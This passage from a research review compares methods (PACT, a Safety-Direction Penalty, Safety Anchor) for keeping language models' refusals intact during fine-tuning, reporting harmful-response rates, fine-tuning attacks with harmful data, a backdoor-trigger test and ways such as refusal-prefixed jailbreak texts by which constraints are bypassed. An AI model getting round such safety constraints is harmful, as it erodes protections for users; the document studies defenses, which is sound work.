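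The researchers evaluated these choices on HEx-PHI, the same benchmark they use to report the results, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would on new requests. The harmful rate also did not change consistently with the penalty's strength. In the 3B model, it was 7.7% at a strength of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5.

### What the penalty restored

Both models' rates of harmful responses returned to about their original levels, though in different ways, and neither model learned to reason reliably to a refusal.

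The 7B model mostly stopped reasoning on harmful requests. The share of responses with a reasoning trace fell from 60% to 18%, but the share of harmful responses among those with a trace hardly changed, going from 39% to 42%. PreSafe deliberately trains a similar behavior, in which the model refuses before doing any reasoning.

The 3B model wrote a trace every time, and only 10.0% of its responses were harmful (see table), the same rate as the original model. But it behaved differently from the original. Only 89 of the 270 responses counted as refusals were ordinary refusals. The other 181 contained traces that looped until the model refused or ran out of tokens, and 56 of those included some harmful content.

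The researchers found the original problem, which they define as a loss of safety while reasoning ability stays the same or improves, only in these two models. After similar training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B, but both models became worse at competition math. Qwen2.5-14B also became slightly safer in two training runs, but it wrote a trace for only 1 of the 300 harmful requests, so it had hardly learned the behavior that caused harm in the smaller models. When the researchers trained the 3B model on math solutions without marked traces, its rate of harmful answers rose only to 12.7% and its reasoning scores fell.

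Despite these exceptions, Kini and colleagues found that models consistently became less safe when they learned to reason, whether through supervised training, reinforcement learning or distillation.

Protecting a single direction may also not be enough in a model that already reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that refusal is less cleanly localized in reasoning models than in chat models. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing hidden states in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B until it wrote compliant traces for requests it normally refused. When they restored the hidden states but kept the traces, the model still complied about half the time, so the text of a trace can cause compliance without any lasting change inside the model.

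### A related penalty under attack

Nobody has published a test of the Safety-Direction Penalty with harmful training data, but Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. Their method penalizes movement along a refusal direction at every response token and in every layer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 6,659 step-by-step reasoning examples, 10,000 everyday dialogues and 100 harmful examples, then measured the average attack success rate over six sets of requests and jailbreaks.

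| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1% |
| Ordinary | 67.1% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 56.0% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 39.8% |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 safety examples | 46.4% |
| Strong early penalty, with 1,000 safety examples | 15.2% |

The penalty helps against an attack, but the attack still succeeds often unless the provider adds safety data. The penalty works best early in training, which is when the refusal direction moves most, according to Du and colleagues. The warm-up in constrained fine-tuning is also meant to protect the model during this early period.

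### The argument from redundant parameters

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha et al., 2026) argues that limits on a model's internals fail because a large model can produce the same harmful output in many ways, so training can satisfy the limits and still lead to that output. The paper presents three experiments to support this.

- They trained a model on harmful examples with a penalty on how far its weights moved. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance stayed near 0.9 while the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%.
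- They penalized changes in hidden states instead. Between steps 120 and 480, the average change stayed near 35 while harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%.
- They restricted each weight update to the form ΔW = BAᵀ, with A a random vector that never changed and B the only part in training. All eight random choices of A produced a model that gave harmful responses more than 65% of the time, and the eight updates were nearly perpendicular to each other.

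They also prove that a random vector A almost always allows some progress. The gradient for B is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by A, and a random A has zero probability of making that product zero. The proof guarantees only that a first small step can reduce the loss. The evidence that further training restores harmful behavior comes from the eight runs.

The first two experiments show that the total amount of change is a poor measure of safety. A penalty on total distance penalizes a dangerous change as much as a harmless one of the same size, so these experiments don't show that every internal constraint fails.

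### Anchoring the last state before the response

Lu and colleagues constrain the final layer instead, where no later layer can undo the constraint. The model computes each token's raw score as the dot product of the final hidden state and a fixed vector for that token. To make a harmful token likely, training has to move the final hidden state toward that token's vector.

The provider picks a few harmful prompts a, called anchors, such as a question about building a bomb. It stores the original model's final-layer state at the last token of each, and adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

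L = L_task + 50 × average over a of ‖h_θ(a) − h_ref(a)‖²

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the training data. On average, the model gave harmful responses 70.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 25.1% after constrained fine-tuning and 5.7% with Safety Anchor, which performed the tasks as well as ordinary fine-tuning. On movie-review classification, Safety Anchor kept the harmful response rate between 4% and about 10% in three model families, even when 30% of the training data was harmful. In a backdoor test, it reduced harmful responses to requests containing the trigger from 65.7% to 4.7%. The defense also remained effective through 50 passes over the data.

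A single anchor lowered the harmful rate from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how close the model's final states for other harmful requests are to the anchor's. The average squared distance is 2.5 for unseen harmful requests, compared with 6.8 for movie reviews, so keeping the anchor's state in place tends to keep the states for other harmful requests in place too.

But the model directly uses the final state at the last prompt token only to predict the first output token. If that state matches the original exactly, so does the distribution over that token. Lu and colleagues' method is in effect a first-token constraint applied to the provider's prompts instead of the customer's data, though they don't describe it this way.

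That suits chat models, but in a reasoning model the same penalty would mainly preserve the probability of "Okay". Later tokens use only the earlier layers, so the penalty wouldn't directly protect any information about refusing that they take from there. Lu and colleagues' argument about harmful tokens applies equally to every later token, but Safety Anchor doesn't directly constrain any of those.

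A provider could extend the method by having the original model write traces that end in refusal, then anchoring the final state at every token of those traces. If the match were exact, each of these traces would keep its original probability. It is unclear whether this would protect the many other traces the model might write, and it would take more computation than using a few short anchors.

### Whether the other methods share the weakness

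Lu and colleagues' objection applies most directly to the Safety-Direction Penalty, which constrains one direction in some layers. When the penalty covered layers 20 to 26, the 3B model's states kept moving in later layers. When it covered only layers 20 and 21, movement in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they moved their anchor to earlier layers. The rate of harmful responses was 76.8% with the anchor in layer 2 and 55.9% with it in layer 30, and fell to 5.8% only with it in the final layer, 32.

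The penalty still worked on harmless reasoning data, perhaps because nothing in that data rewards harmful answers. Training on such data may bypass the constraint by accident, but it does not consistently push the model to do so. Harmful examples would, and the 56.0% that Du and colleagues measured with a moderate penalty in every layer suggests how much protection might then remain.

PACT largely avoids the original objection because it constrains output probabilities. Any change in the probabilities of the safety words on the training text affects the penalty, no matter how training rearranges the weights. But the penalty constrains only 50 tokens, and a model can use words such as "educational" or "hypothetical" to turn toward compliance in its reasoning trace. A list built from refusals is unlikely to contain those words.

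### Cost, access and attackers

| | PACT | Safety-Direction Penalty | Safety Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of training | 1.6 times the time, 1.8 times the memory | 3B: about 4 GPU-hours instead of 1; 7B: about 20 instead of 15 | 1.07 times the time |
| What the provider needs | Base model, harmful requests | 520 harmful requests with two answers each, tests to choose layers | 1 to 8 harmful prompts |
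| Tested with long traces | No | Yes | No |
| Tested with harmful training data | Yes, up to 30% | No | Yes, up to 30% |

In the same test as PACT, constrained fine-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, so the main extra resource PACT needs is memory. The Safety-Direction Penalty also needs about two GPU-hours of measurements, and another full training run if the first choice of layers fails.

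Like constrained fine-tuning, all three methods require control over the loss function. PACT also needs a base model with the same vocabulary, which a company hosting another developer's open-weight model may not have. The other two methods need access to hidden states, which whoever runs the training already has.

None of the attacks was tailored to the defense it faced. The closest was a test of PACT in which Wang and colleagues added persuasive jailbreak texts to the training data, each preceded by "I'm sorry, I can't help you." With PACT, attack success on HarmBench was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for the same texts without the refusal and about 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. Safety Anchor would probably be less effective than PACT against such data, because a model can learn to keep its usual first token and comply afterward.
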